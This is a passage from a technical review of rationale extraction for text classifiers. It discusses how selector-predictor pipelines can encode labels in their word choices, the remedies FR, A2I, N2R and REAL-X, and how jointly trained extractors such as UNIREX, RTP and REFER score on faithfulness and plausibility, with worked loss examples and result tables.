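Another approach is to stop the predictor from adapting to bad selections early in training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, do this with A2R. It adds a second predictor that receives every word, with some weighted more heavily than others, and training penalises disagreement between the two predictors. If the main predictor starts to predict from punctuation, the penalty pulls it towards the predictions of the second, whose input includes "superb". But once a code conveys the right label reliably, the two predictors agree and the penalty no longer has any effect.

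Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the predictor usually learns faster than the selector, so it can adapt to uninformative selections before the selector improves. The basic pipeline matched human highlights best when they set the predictor's learning rate to about a fifth of the selector's. Their method, FR, avoids this tuning by having the two networks share an encoder, the part that turns words into vectors, and keeping only their small output layers separate. The selector and predictor then learn at the same pace, and the encoder processes full texts as well as the selected words.

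To test FR, researchers first taught the selector a code, which was to keep the first word of a review for one label and drop it for the other. They stopped this pretraining at different levels of the code's reliability, then trained the whole pipeline as normal to predict palate ratings.

| Reliability of the planted code | Basic pipeline: accuracy | Basic pipeline: token F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: token F1 |
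|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| about 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| about 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

In the last row, the basic pipeline is more accurate than FR, but its highlights barely overlap with the human ones, so someone who monitored only accuracy would have chosen the broken model.

A similar test began training with a bad predictor instead of a bad selector. In the hardest setting for palate, A2R's token F1 was 0.6, no better than the basic pipeline's, while FR's was 52.9. When neither component was deliberately made bad at the start, FR also matched human highlights better than A2R on all six beer and hotel tasks, for example by 82.8 to 72.5 on beer appearance.

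Liu, Wang and colleagues also give a proof that, after ideal training, FR's predictor gives the same output for every uninformative rationale, which would make codes impossible. The proof is less convincing than the experiments because they infer that if adding a meaningless word leaves the prediction unchanged, the selection must be unchanged too. But a selector can pick different words and still get the same prediction, for example if its code has two ways of signalling "positive".

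*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training the selector and predictor together lets the selector encode predictions in its choice of words. Its alternative, REAL-X, prevents this by training the predictor on random subsets of the input instead of the selector's choices, so that it learns to estimate the label from any subset. Random subsets contain full stops equally often in positive and negative reviews, so this predictor would give a lone "." a probability of about 0.5, and training would not reward the selector for choosing it.

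They also use an independent predictor of this kind, EVAL-X, to evaluate other methods by scoring their finished rationales. If a pipeline's own predictor is accurate on its rationales but EVAL-X is not, the selector has probably encoded the label. EVAL-X is useful because it never had a chance to learn the selector's encoding, though its scores can still be inflated in other ways.

### Attacking the predictor

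Liu, Niu and colleagues used reviews of beer aroma to train a selector whose only objective was to keep about 10 percent of each text, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these snippets still reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58 percent accurate on the same snippets. They conclude that the snippets contained little real sentiment, and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns that the selection had linked to the labels.

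The predictor trained on snippets did poorly on new reviews, so it may just have memorised its training examples. This simpler explanation wouldn't require any link between selection and label. The 58 percent may also underestimate how much sentiment the snippets contained, because the full-text predictor had never seen fragments. Carton and colleagues found that retraining on highlighted text often recovers much of the lost accuracy. The experiment still shows that high training accuracy is not evidence of a meaningful rationale.

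Their method, A2I, goes looking for codes. It adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that "." means positive, the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on words like "superb", the attacker will rarely find one there. With two labels, training alternates between two steps:

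attacker: minimise CE(wrong label, prediction from attacker's words)

selector and predictor: minimise CE(correct label, prediction from selector's words) + CE([0.5, 0.5], prediction from attacker's words)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The last term is the correction, which trains the predictor, but not the selector, to make uncertain predictions on whatever the attacker found.

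An obvious worry is that many negative reviews contain some real praise. The attacker will pick it, and the correction will teach the predictor to ignore genuine evidence. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector finds a given positive phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker finds it. The predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase then settles at

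1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this never falls below 0.75, so the predictor still gets the label right.

The same formula shows why the selector does better with real evidence than with a code. A full stop is available in every review, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and the probability is 0.75. For praise found in every positive review but only a fifth of negative ones, the probability is 0.92. The full stop is still of some use after the correction, but the selector can now lower its loss from 0.29 to 0.09 by switching to real praise.

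The attacker succeeded very often in the basic pipeline, which is better evidence of label encoding than the snippet experiment. With the correction, its success rate fell to around 50 percent, about chance. Token F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, and A2I also improved FR in most settings.

The size of these gains is doubtful because each text result comes from a single training run. Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that the gains can't be luck because they are consistent across twelve settings. But *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, repeated four of the tasks with five runs each and found far smaller differences in token F1.

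| Task | Basic pipeline, one run | With A2I, one run | Basic pipeline, five runs | With A2I, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 |

The rationales covered about 10 percent of the text in the single runs and 15 percent in the later ones, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. Still, the gain on hotel service shrank from 13.6 points to 0.3, which is well within the variation between runs. The clearest benefit in the later runs is stability, with the spread between runs on beer aroma falling from 10.4 points to 2.5.

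### Is predicting the label the right goal for a selector?

Nearly all of these methods train the selector to choose words that help predict the label. In the language of information theory, they maximise the mutual information between the rationale Z and the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the rationale, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty afterwards. Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that this criterion, maximum mutual information (MMI), rewards the selector too little for finding a complete rationale.

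They give the example of a comment that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Either half alone shows that the comment is positive, so once the selector has found one half, adding the other barely helps. Suppose the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.5 with no evidence, 0.95 with one half and 0.99 with both. The first half lowers the loss by 0.64 and the second by only 0.04, so the gradient for selecting the second half is weak.

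To check this on real reviews, Liu, Deng and colleagues replaced some of the words in the human highlights with random words from the same review, then gave the results to the predictor of a trained pipeline. Once more than about 60 percent of the words were from the original highlights, restoring the rest improved accuracy and loss much less than restoring the earlier ones had.

Their replacement, N2R, ignores the label when it trains the selector. The predictor's encoder turns the selected words into a vector, written Enc(Z), and the selector tries to make that vector as long as possible:

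selector: minimise −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

predictor: minimise CE(correct label, prediction from Z)

The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weights respond strongly to features it has learned and weakly to others, so familiar, useful input tends to produce long vectors and noise short ones. In the word-replacement test, the vector's length grew at an increasing rate as the share of genuine words rose.

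Over five runs, N2R raised token F1 from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 on hotel cleanliness. The gains on beer aroma and hotel service were smaller, at 2.9 and 1.8 points. Training the selector on both goals at once did even better, with an F1 of 75.2 on beer appearance. This fits the argument, because the label is most useful for finding the first pieces of evidence and the vector's length for finding the rest.

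N2R was designed to find incomplete evidence and doesn't directly prevent label encoding. It removes the most obvious incentive to encode the label, because the selector no longer gets feedback on whether it has conveyed the right answer. But the predictor's encoder determines which inputs produce long vectors, so if the predictor has learned to rely on punctuation, the selector may still learn to pick punctuation.

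### Faithful to the data or to the model?

Most of the results for FR, A2I and N2R are token F1 scores, which measure agreement with human highlights. Very low agreement with high accuracy is a good warning sign of a code, as the planted-code experiment shows. High agreement does not rule out a code, because Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector would also pick words that people find sensible.

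The choice of measure reflects a different aim. Liu, Niu and colleagues describe their work as "data-centric", meaning that it tries to find which words in a text are related to the label, rather than explain what one particular model did. Human highlights are a reasonable standard for that purpose, but not for explaining to someone why a model turned down their loan.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose predict-select-verify as a more direct way to prevent codes. The predictor first answers from the full text. A selector then picks words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selection can't influence an answer the predictor has already given, so it has nothing to encode, and the pipeline avoids its usual loss of accuracy. The highlight guarantees less, though, because it shows only that the selected words are enough to support the answer. The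 predictor may have relied on other words when it read the full text.

Brinner and Zarrieß build a similar principle into training. A single network classifies the full text and, in the same pass, outputs a mask for each label. It then classifies masked copies of the text. Training uses the results to adjust the masks, but not to change how the network classifies the copies, so the network never learns to read a code from the masked text.

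## How is an extractor trained jointly with the model it explains?

A jointly trained extractor is a network that learns to highlight words while the task model learns to classify the text. The task model always reads the full text, so a bad highlight doesn't remove any evidence from its input. The highlights can still be unfaithful. An extractor trained only on annotators' highlights would leave out Pellow's name even if the task model relied on it.

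Developers can fix this mismatch by training the model to depend on the highlighted words, or by training the extractor to highlight the words the model depends on. Either can improve the usual faithfulness scores, but the first does so by changing the model to fit the existing highlights, and only the second gives a better description of the original model.

### The losses in UNIREX

UNIREX, the framework of Chan and colleagues, mainly changes the model. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

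total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

Each α is a weight that the developer chooses. The first three losses use cross-entropy, written CE, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For the review "the plot is dull but the acting is superb", with "superb" highlighted, the values are:

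| Input | Probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| full text | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| rationale removed | 0.35 | 1.050 |
| rationale only | 0.84 | 0.174 |

The task loss is the cross-entropy on the full text, 0.105. The two faithfulness losses compare that number with the other two:

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m_c, CE(full text) − CE(rationale removed)) + m_c

sufficiency loss = max(−m_s, CE(rationale only) − CE(full text)) + m_s

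The margins m_c and m_s set the point at which further improvement stops counting. With margins of 1 and 0.1, the losses are:

comprehensiveness loss = max(−1, 0.105 − 1.050) + 1 = 0.055

sufficiency loss = max(−0.1, 0.174 − 0.105) + 0.1 = 0.169

Without a margin, the model could keep lowering the comprehensiveness loss by making ever worse predictions on texts with the rationale removed, and this could outweigh the other losses. With a margin of 1, the loss reaches zero once the probability of "positive" without "superb" falls from 0.35 to 0.33.

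Because of its margin, the sufficiency loss is still above zero when "superb" alone gives the same probability as the full text. It reaches zero only when "superb" alone gives a probability of 0.995, which is higher than the whole review gives. In effect, the loss trains the model to predict without the words outside the rationale. Chan and colleagues also tried penalising the absolute difference between the two cross-entropies, which penalises the model for doing better on the rationale than on the full text.

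The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses use the correct label, although the corresponding scores use the predicted one. Chan and colleagues chose the correct label to keep training stable, because the model's predictions change as it learns. They also compute both losses at several rationale lengths and average the results. With five lengths, each training example needs eleven passes through the task model, one for the full text and two for each length.

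The plausibility loss compares the extractor's output with the gold rationale. For each word, the extractor gives a probability q that annotators would mark it:

plausibility loss = −(sum of log q over gold words) − (sum of log(1 − q) over all other words)

Suppose the extractor gives "superb" a probability of 0.9, "dull" 0.5, "acting" 0.4 and each of the other six words 0.05. The gold rationale is "acting" and "superb", so the loss is 2.02, mostly from the low probability for "acting" and the high one for "dull". The formula printed in *UNIREX* contains only the sum over gold words, which an extractor could reduce to zero by giving every word a probability of 1. Chan and colleagues call their loss binary cross-entropy, which normally also includes a sum over the non-gold words, so the omission is probably only in the notation.

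With all three weights at 0.5, the total for this review is 0.105 + 0.5 × (0.055 + 0.169 + 2.02), or about 1.23. Chan and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each weight and found that 0.5 usually worked best for the two faithfulness losses.

Adding up the terms shows what the task model learns from. As long as neither faithfulness loss has reached zero, its part of the total is, apart from constants,

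(1 + α_c − α_s) × CE(full text) − α_c × CE(rationale removed) + α_s × CE(rationale only)

The model therefore trains on three versions of each review. It learns to answer correctly from the full text and from the rationale alone, and to be unsure or wrong when the rationale is missing. Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 contrast examples had a similar purpose. The formula also implies that the two weights should not differ too much. The sufficiency loss falls when the model does worse on the full text, so a large α_s weakens the incentive to classify well. This effect cancels out when the two weights are equal.

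### What to do when few texts have highlights

Annotators' highlights are expensive, so UNIREX can also train on data in which only some texts have them. It sets the plausibility loss to zero for the rest and applies the other losses to every text. To keep highlighted texts from being too rare in training, the program puts some in every batch and reuses them as often as necessary.

In experiments with scarce highlights, Chan and colleagues filled half of each 32-text batch this way. If 0.5 percent of SST's 6,920 training snippets have highlights, the extractor trains on each of those 35 snippets nearly 200 times in one pass through the other data, which could lead it to memorise them. The task model trains on them just as often, but it also learns from thousands of other snippets.

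### Fitting the model to the rationale

Chan and colleagues built two main versions of UNIREX. In one, the task model and the extractor are two complete language models with separate encoders. In the other, they share a single encoder that turns the words into vectors. One small output layer uses these vectors to predict the label, and another uses them to score the words. The table shows which losses train each part.

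| Version | Part | Task loss | Faithfulness losses | Plausibility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | task model | yes | yes | no |
| Separate encoders | extractor | no | no | yes |
| Shared encoder | encoder | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared encoder | label output layer | yes | yes | no |
| Shared encoder | word-score output layer | no | no | yes |

Gradients from the faithfulness losses don't reach the separate extractor because the top-k% rule's yes/no choices block them, as in a select-predict pipeline. The extractor therefore learns only from human highlights, and the task model learns to depend on whatever the extractor picks.

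In the byline example, the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.95 on Pellow's full review and 0.93 without "drags" and "fall flat". With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.98. This loss does not update the extractor, which keeps highlighting the criticism. The task model can reduce the loss by becoming less confident when the criticism is removed, even though Pellow's name remains. If it does this by relying less on the byline, the highlight becomes faithful, and the model may also classify Pellow's rare positive reviews more accurately. But it might instead learn to be less confident whenever words are missing, which would improve the score without making the explanation more faithful.

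On SST, Chan and colleagues' separate-encoder version had a comprehensiveness of 0.142 when trained without the faithfulness losses and 0.319 when trained with them. The extractor learned from the same human highlights in both cases, so nearly all of the gain must come from changes in the task model.

A task model can even learn to depend on words that people consider irrelevant. In another test, Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with the gold rationales, and then with the words that the gold rationales left out. After training with the faithfulness losses, comprehensiveness was 0.232 for the gold words and 0.242 for the others, and accuracy was about 94 percent in both cases. Sufficiency was worse for the others, at 0.357 compared with 0.249, so the model could adapt to them only to a limited extent.

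In the shared-encoder version, the faithfulness losses do affect the extractor, because training the task model on masked inputs also changes the vectors from which the extractor computes its scores. Chan and colleagues describe this as an approximation to end-to-end training, but it is a loose one, because the losses still provide no information about which words would have been a better choice. A more plausible benefit is that the extractor can use the same vectors as the classifier, which may help it find the words that affect the prediction.

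The framework can also use an attribution algorithm, such as integrated gradients, instead of a learned extractor. Training can then adapt only the task model, as in the saliency guided training of Ismail and colleagues.

### Fitting the rationale to the model

The rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), the single network that Brinner and Zarrieß designed to avoid label encoding, works the other way round. Its classifier trains only on unaltered text, and its masks, one for each label, train to explain what the classifier does. For every word i and every label, the network outputs a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ. The mask value mⱼ of word j, between 0 and 1, then depends on the weights of the words around it:

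influence of word i on word j = wᵢ × exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ)

mⱼ = sigmoid(sum of all influences on word j)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between words i and j. A large σ spreads a word's weight over its neighbours, so the mask tends to cover phrases. The table shows this for the last three words of the review, with the other words ignored and every σ set to 3, the value that training pushes σ towards.

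| Word | Weight w | Mask value without spreading | Mask value with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| acting | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| is | −1 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| superb | 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Spreading lets the mask keep the whole phrase "acting is superb". Without it, the mask would mostly remove "is" and leave "acting" and "superb" as separate words.

Following MaRC, the network then makes one copy of the text that keeps the highlighted words and one that removes them, using the mask values to blend in padding. The same network classifies both copies, and two losses score the mask for the correct label:

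keeping loss = CE(kept text)

removal loss = max(0, p(correct label | removed text) − α)

Because of the threshold α, the removed text doesn't have to drive the probability to zero. If α is 0.2, a probability of 0.35 gives a penalty of 0.15, and any probability below 0.2 gives none.

These losses closely resemble UNIREX's, but they train the weights that produce the mask. The network's weights are treated as fixed while it classifies the altered copies. Gradients pass back through the copies to the mask values, and from there to the weights that produced the mask. This is possible because the mask values are continuous and no top-k% rule blocks the gradients.

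For Pellow's review, the keeping loss is low if the mask covers the byline, and the removal loss is high if it doesn't, so training on these losses would push RTP to highlight "Pellow". Brinner and Zarrieß accept that RTP's rationales may not overlap much with human ones when the model reasons differently from people.

In Brinner and Zarrieß's model, the label and the masks come from the same encoder, so training the masks also changes the vectors that the classifier uses. They give each mask loss a weight of 5 and the classification loss a weight of 2, so the effect could be large, but they saw no fall in classification scores.

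Two more terms shape the mask. One penalises the average mask value to keep the rationale short, and the other pulls each σ towards 3. Neither term uses human highlights, but Brinner and Zarrieß used highlights from the validation data to choose which epoch's network to keep, so the rationales still depended partly on human help.

The classifier never trains on blended text, so it may react to it in odd ways that a mask could exploit. MaRC has the same problem and adjusts its mask to one text at a time. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that RTP is less vulnerable because it learns from many texts. An odd reaction to one text is unlikely to recur in the others, while useful evidence such as "superb" recurs often. But RTP needs a second pass through the network during training, and more epochs because the masks take longer to learn than the labels.

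### Letting both adapt

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, keep UNIREX's four losses and its separate networks, but find a way to send the faithfulness losses to the extractor too. They estimate the missing gradient by asking how the selection would change if the scores moved in a direction that lowers the loss:

gradient for the scores ≈ top-k(s + ε) − top-k(s − λ × g + ε)

Here s is the list of word scores, ε is random noise, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask. The top-k function returns 1 for each selected word and 0 for the rest. The step size λ sets how far the scores move. *REFER* uses Adaptive Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation (AIMLE), which chooses λ automatically. The paper's formula has a plus sign before λ, apparently a misprint, since a plus would favour words that increase the loss.

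Suppose the extractor may pick two words from the review and currently picks "superb" and "dull". Leaving out the noise and setting λ to 1, the calculation could look like this:

| Word | Score s | g | s − g | Selected now | Selected after the move | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dull | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| acting | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

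Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "dull" falls and the score for "acting" rises. The extractor has learned from the task model's response that "acting" would be the better choice, which it cannot do in UNIREX's separate-encoder version.

The task model still trains on the masked inputs, so each network now adapts to the other. In the byline example, the extractor might start to highlight "Pellow" while the model starts to rely on the criticism. The loss weights and early training would determine which words the two settle on, and a reader couldn't tell from the final highlight which network had changed.

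This also brings back the risk of label encoding, because the task model learns to predict the correct label from the highlighted words alone, and the extractor's loss now falls when it succeeds. The comprehensiveness loss gives some protection, much as the complement predictor does in a pipeline, and the plausibility loss discourages meaningless highlights such as full stops. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also trained a version without the plausibility loss, which is protected only by the comprehensiveness loss.

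The location of human highlights can reveal the label. In e-SNLI, annotators were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence when the label was "neutral". An extractor that imitates them will tend to do the same, and a task model trained on the highlighted words alone could learn to answer "neutral" whenever its input has no words from the first sentence. This can happen in UNIREX too, even though its extractor gets no reward for helping the task model.

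### Training for consistency and confidence

Joint training can target properties besides faithfulness. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) adds up to three objectives to the usual losses for the label and the human highlights. Its network takes the entire document as input and scores how important each sentence is for each possible label. The explanation consists of whole sentences, selected using the scores for the predicted label.

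For the faithfulness objective, the program decides at random which sentences to keep, using each sentence's score as its probability. It classifies the selected sentences and the unselected ones separately, and then computes a reward:

reward = (answers preserved by selected sentences) − (answers preserved by unselected sentences) − |share selected − target share|

Suppose the selected sentences preserve the original answer in nine of ten documents, and the unselected ones preserve it in six. The reward is 9 − 6 = 3, minus the penalty for selecting too much or too little. This reward is coarser than the losses in UNIREX, because a fall in confidence counts only if it changes the answer.

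The reward is a count and has no gradient, so Atanasova and colleagues use REINFORCE to train the sentence scores. One of their examples is the false claim that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Without the faithfulness objective, the model correctly rejected the claim but highlighted a sentence that gave only her date of birth and profession. With the objective, it highlighted the sentence that names her role.

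The second objective is data consistency, which rewards similar explanations for similar texts. The program hides a few random words and penalises the absolute difference between the sentence scores before and after. The explanation should change when the hidden words are the crucial evidence, so Atanasova and colleagues chose the absolute difference over the squared difference, which would penalise these large changes more heavily. A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful, since an extractor that always highlights the first sentence would do very well on this objective.

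The third objective, confidence indication, is meant to make the sentence scores reflect the model's confidence, so that users can tell from weak scores that a prediction is doubtful. A small linear layer predicts the confidence from the scores' maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation, and training penalises the absolute error. Training can also reduce this error by changing the confidence itself. In one case, adding this objective corrected a wrong prediction on a film review, with a confidence of 0.99 both before and after.

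The reward trains the sentence scores, but it can also change the model's predictions, because the network computes scores and labels from the same encoder and multiplies the scores into its label prediction. There is some evidence that the model did change. When Atanasova and colleagues gave it MultiRC questions and answers without the passage, accuracy was 63.5 percent after ordinary training and 60.1 to 61.4 percent after training with the extra objectives. They take this to mean that the model had come to rely more on the passage. However, the objectives couldn't replace human highlights. Without the highlights, agreement with annotators on the fact-checking dataset FEVER fell from an F1 of 94 to 58 at best.

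The table compares the methods by what their faithfulness objectives change.

| Method | Does the model adapt to the rationale? | Does the rationale adapt to the model? | Human highlights in the training losses | Separate scores for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, separate encoders | yes | no | yes | no |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | yes | only as a side effect | yes | no |
| REFER | yes | yes | yes, but optional | no |
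| RTP | only through the shared encoder | yes | no | yes |
| Atanasova and colleagues | indirectly | yes | yes, but optional | yes |

### When the prediction is wrong

The last column of the table matters most when the model makes a mistake. UNIREX's extractor normally receives only the text, not the predicted label, so with separate encoders it would give the same highlight whether the task model predicted "positive" or "negative". The extractor is trained on evidence that annotators marked for the correct label, so when the prediction is wrong, it is likely to highlight evidence against the model's answer.

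Take the snippet "brilliant cast, dreary film" again, with the correct label "negative". Suppose the extractor highlights "dreary" and the model wrongly predicts "positive", with these probabilities:

| Input | Probability of "negative" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant cast, dreary film | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| brilliant cast, film | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| dreary | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the same margins as before, both faithfulness losses are zero because they use the correct label, "negative". Removing "dreary" makes the model much less likely to give that answer, and "dreary" alone makes it much more likely to. But the evaluation scores use the predicted label, "positive", so comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, both very bad. Training would treat this highlight as perfectly faithful, although it explains the correct answer instead of the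 one the model gave.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but argue that it isn't a serious problem in joint training, because the task model learns both to predict the correct label and to depend on the highlighted words. Their argument is reasonable for SST, where an ordinary model gets about 6 percent of the snippets wrong, but much weaker for CoS-E, where the error rate is 36 percent.

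Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compared REFER's rationales for right and wrong predictions on e-SNLI. Its extractor doesn't receive the predicted label either.

| Score | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.157 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.331 | 0.306 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The paper concludes that the model doesn't rely strongly on the human-like rationales when it is wrong. The sufficiency scores support this, since the highlighted words alone preserved wrong answers much less well than right ones. But comprehensiveness hardly changed, so removing those words still weakened the wrong answers considerably.

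An obvious remedy is to give the extractor the model's prediction. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a vector that represents the label to each word's vector. The extractor could then highlight "brilliant" when the label is "positive" and "dreary" when it is "negative". But during training it receives only correct labels, so it is never trained to explain a wrong prediction. The losses also don't measure whether the highlighted words affect the prediction. The extractor learns which words annotators would mark for a given label, and these may not be the words that affected the model's prediction.

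RTP's separate masks offer a similar choice, but they are learned from the classifier's responses instead of human highlights. However, the keeping and removal losses apply only to the mask for the correct label. On a negative review, the "positive" mask is therefore trained only to be small and smooth. If RTP misclassifies that review as positive, the "positive" mask has to rely on what the network learned from positive reviews.

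The faithfulness reward of Atanasova and colleagues comes closest to training on mistakes, because it compares the model's answers on masked inputs with its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. But they found that the reward had little effect on the explanations of wrong predictions. Their loss for human highlights may be partly responsible. It trains the sentence scores for the predicted label to match the annotators' evidence for the correct label, which works against the reward when the two labels differ.

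## Do jointly trained extractors meet all three demands?

On short texts, jointly trained extractors come close to giving faithful and plausible rationales without making the model less accurate. On long texts, extractors trained on human highlights still give plausible rationales, but simpler methods can give more faithful ones. Most of the evidence comes from Chan and colleagues, who tested UNIREX on five datasets.

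### UNIREX's results

Chan and colleagues used BigBird for both the task model and the extractor, trained each version three times with different random seeds, and averaged the faithfulness scores over the usual five rationale lengths. The table gives the results for the separate-encoder version with all four losses. The last column shows the results for a plain model trained only to predict labels.

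| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Token F1 | Task score | Plain model's task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 72.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| Movies | 0.283 | 0.216 | 93.7 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| CoS-E | 0.293 | 0.321 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MultiRC | 0.135 | 0.165 | 71.9 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| e-SNLI | 0.335 | 0.346 | 87.0 | 77.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

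Accuracy on SST equals the plain model's. On the other four datasets, accuracy or F1 falls by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and some of that is probably chance. Chan and colleagues also trained a separate-encoder version without the faithfulness losses, and it was about a point more accurate on SST than the plain model, even though both task models learned only from labels. The one-point drop on Movies amounts to two of the 200 test reviews. The drop on MultiRC is harder to attribute to chance, though the shared-encoder version lost only 0.6 points there. All of these drops are small compared with the 15 points that the FRESH pipeline lost on SST in the same experiments.

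The extractor also matches human highlights far better than any of the four attribution formulas. On Movies its AUPRC is 93.7, while the best formula reached 13.3. Its token F1 is close to that of individual annotators, who score about 65 on CoS-E and 80 on e-SNLI against the reference highlights. These results are less surprising given that the extractor was trained on highlights from the same datasets, including more than half a million from e-SNLI.

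### The trade-off on long texts

The faithfulness results are more uneven. The table compares the learned extractor with the version of UNIREX that uses integrated gradients instead and trains without human highlights.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, learned extractor | AUPRC, integrated gradients | AUPRC, learned extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.292 | 0.319 | 48.1 | 85.8 |
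| Movies | 0.505 | 0.283 | 9.1 | 93.7 |
| CoS-E | 0.297 | 0.293 | 47.0 | 76.4 |
| MultiRC | 0.505 | 0.135 | 18.8 | 71.9 |
| e-SNLI | 0.330 | 0.335 | 45.3 | 87.0 |

On SST, CoS-E and e-SNLI, the learned extractor is about as comprehensive as integrated gradients and much closer to what people mark, so it gains plausibility with little or no loss of faithfulness. On MultiRC, the developer has to choose between integrated gradients, whose highlights the model depends on heavily but which match human ones barely better than chance, and the learned extractor, whose highlights match human ones much better but matter less to the model. Sufficiency on MultiRC also favors integrated gradients, at −0.071 against 0.165 for the learned extractor. Movies follows the same pattern, although the learned extractor's comprehensiveness had a spread of 0.217 between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

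The learned extractor does not reliably beat the plain gradient, the simplest formula, applied to an ordinary model. It has better comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SST and e-SNLI. On Movies and CoS-E, it is better on one score and worse on the other. On MultiRC, it is worse on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.135 compared with the gradient's 0.222.

Text length probably explains much of this. A 774-word film review repeats its verdict many times, so deleting the phrases that people marked leaves the model with plenty of other evidence. In a 19-word snippet, one or two words often determine how both people and the model classify it. MultiRC poses a further difficulty because its annotators marked whole sentences, while the extractor has to pick about four words at the shortest rationale length. The human highlights don't show which words in a marked sentence matter most.

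### One score for all three demands

To rank methods on everything at once, Chan and colleagues invented the Normalized Relative Gain, or NRG. It rescales each raw score z by the worst and best scores among the methods compared:

NRG(z) = (z − worst) / (best − worst)

The best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, whether the raw score is one where higher or lower is better. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency average into a faithfulness score, AUPRC and token F1 into a plausibility score, and the composite is the mean of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. For the separate-encoder version on SST:

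comprehensiveness: (0.319 − 0.012) / (0.319 − 0.012) = 1

sufficiency: (0.342 − 0.167) / (0.342 − 0) = 0.51

faithfulness: (1 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.76

plausibility: 1, because it has the best AUPRC and the best token F1

task performance: (93.81 − 78.78) / (94.86 − 78.78) = 0.93

composite: (0.76 + 1 + 0.93) / 3 = 0.90

Two methods with opposite strengths can get nearly the same composite score. On MultiRC, UNIREX with integrated gradients gets 0.71 and the separate-encoder version gets 0.75. The first scores 0.96 for faithfulness and 0.24 for plausibility, and the second scores 0.33 and 1.00. Someone auditing a model for shortcuts would want the first, but couldn't tell that from the composite. Chan and colleagues do say users can weight the three demands unequally.

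The headline result is that UNIREX beats the baselines by 32.9 percent. This figure compares average composite scores over the five datasets, which are 0.820 for the shared-encoder version and 0.617 for A2R+P, the A2R pipeline with human highlights added to its training. A2R+P is a poor baseline for comparison because it scored 20.9 percent on CoS-E, where guessing gives 20, and its macro F1 on MultiRC was 41.4. An extractor that only copies annotators, paired with a model that has no faithfulness training, averages 0.748. This is 21 percent above A2R+P, even though its faithfulness score on Movies is 0.02. So most of the headline gain comes from copying people's highlights and letting the model see the full text.

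The composite also depends on which other methods are compared. On SST, the pipelines' low accuracy widens the scale, so a model with 93.81 percent accuracy gets 0.93 for task performance. Without the pipelines, the lowest accuracy would be 92.97 percent, and the same model would get 0.44. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini recalculated the composite for e-SNLI after adding their own results and leaving out several of the attribution methods. The shared-encoder version's composite dropped from 0.864 to 0.838, although its raw scores were the same.

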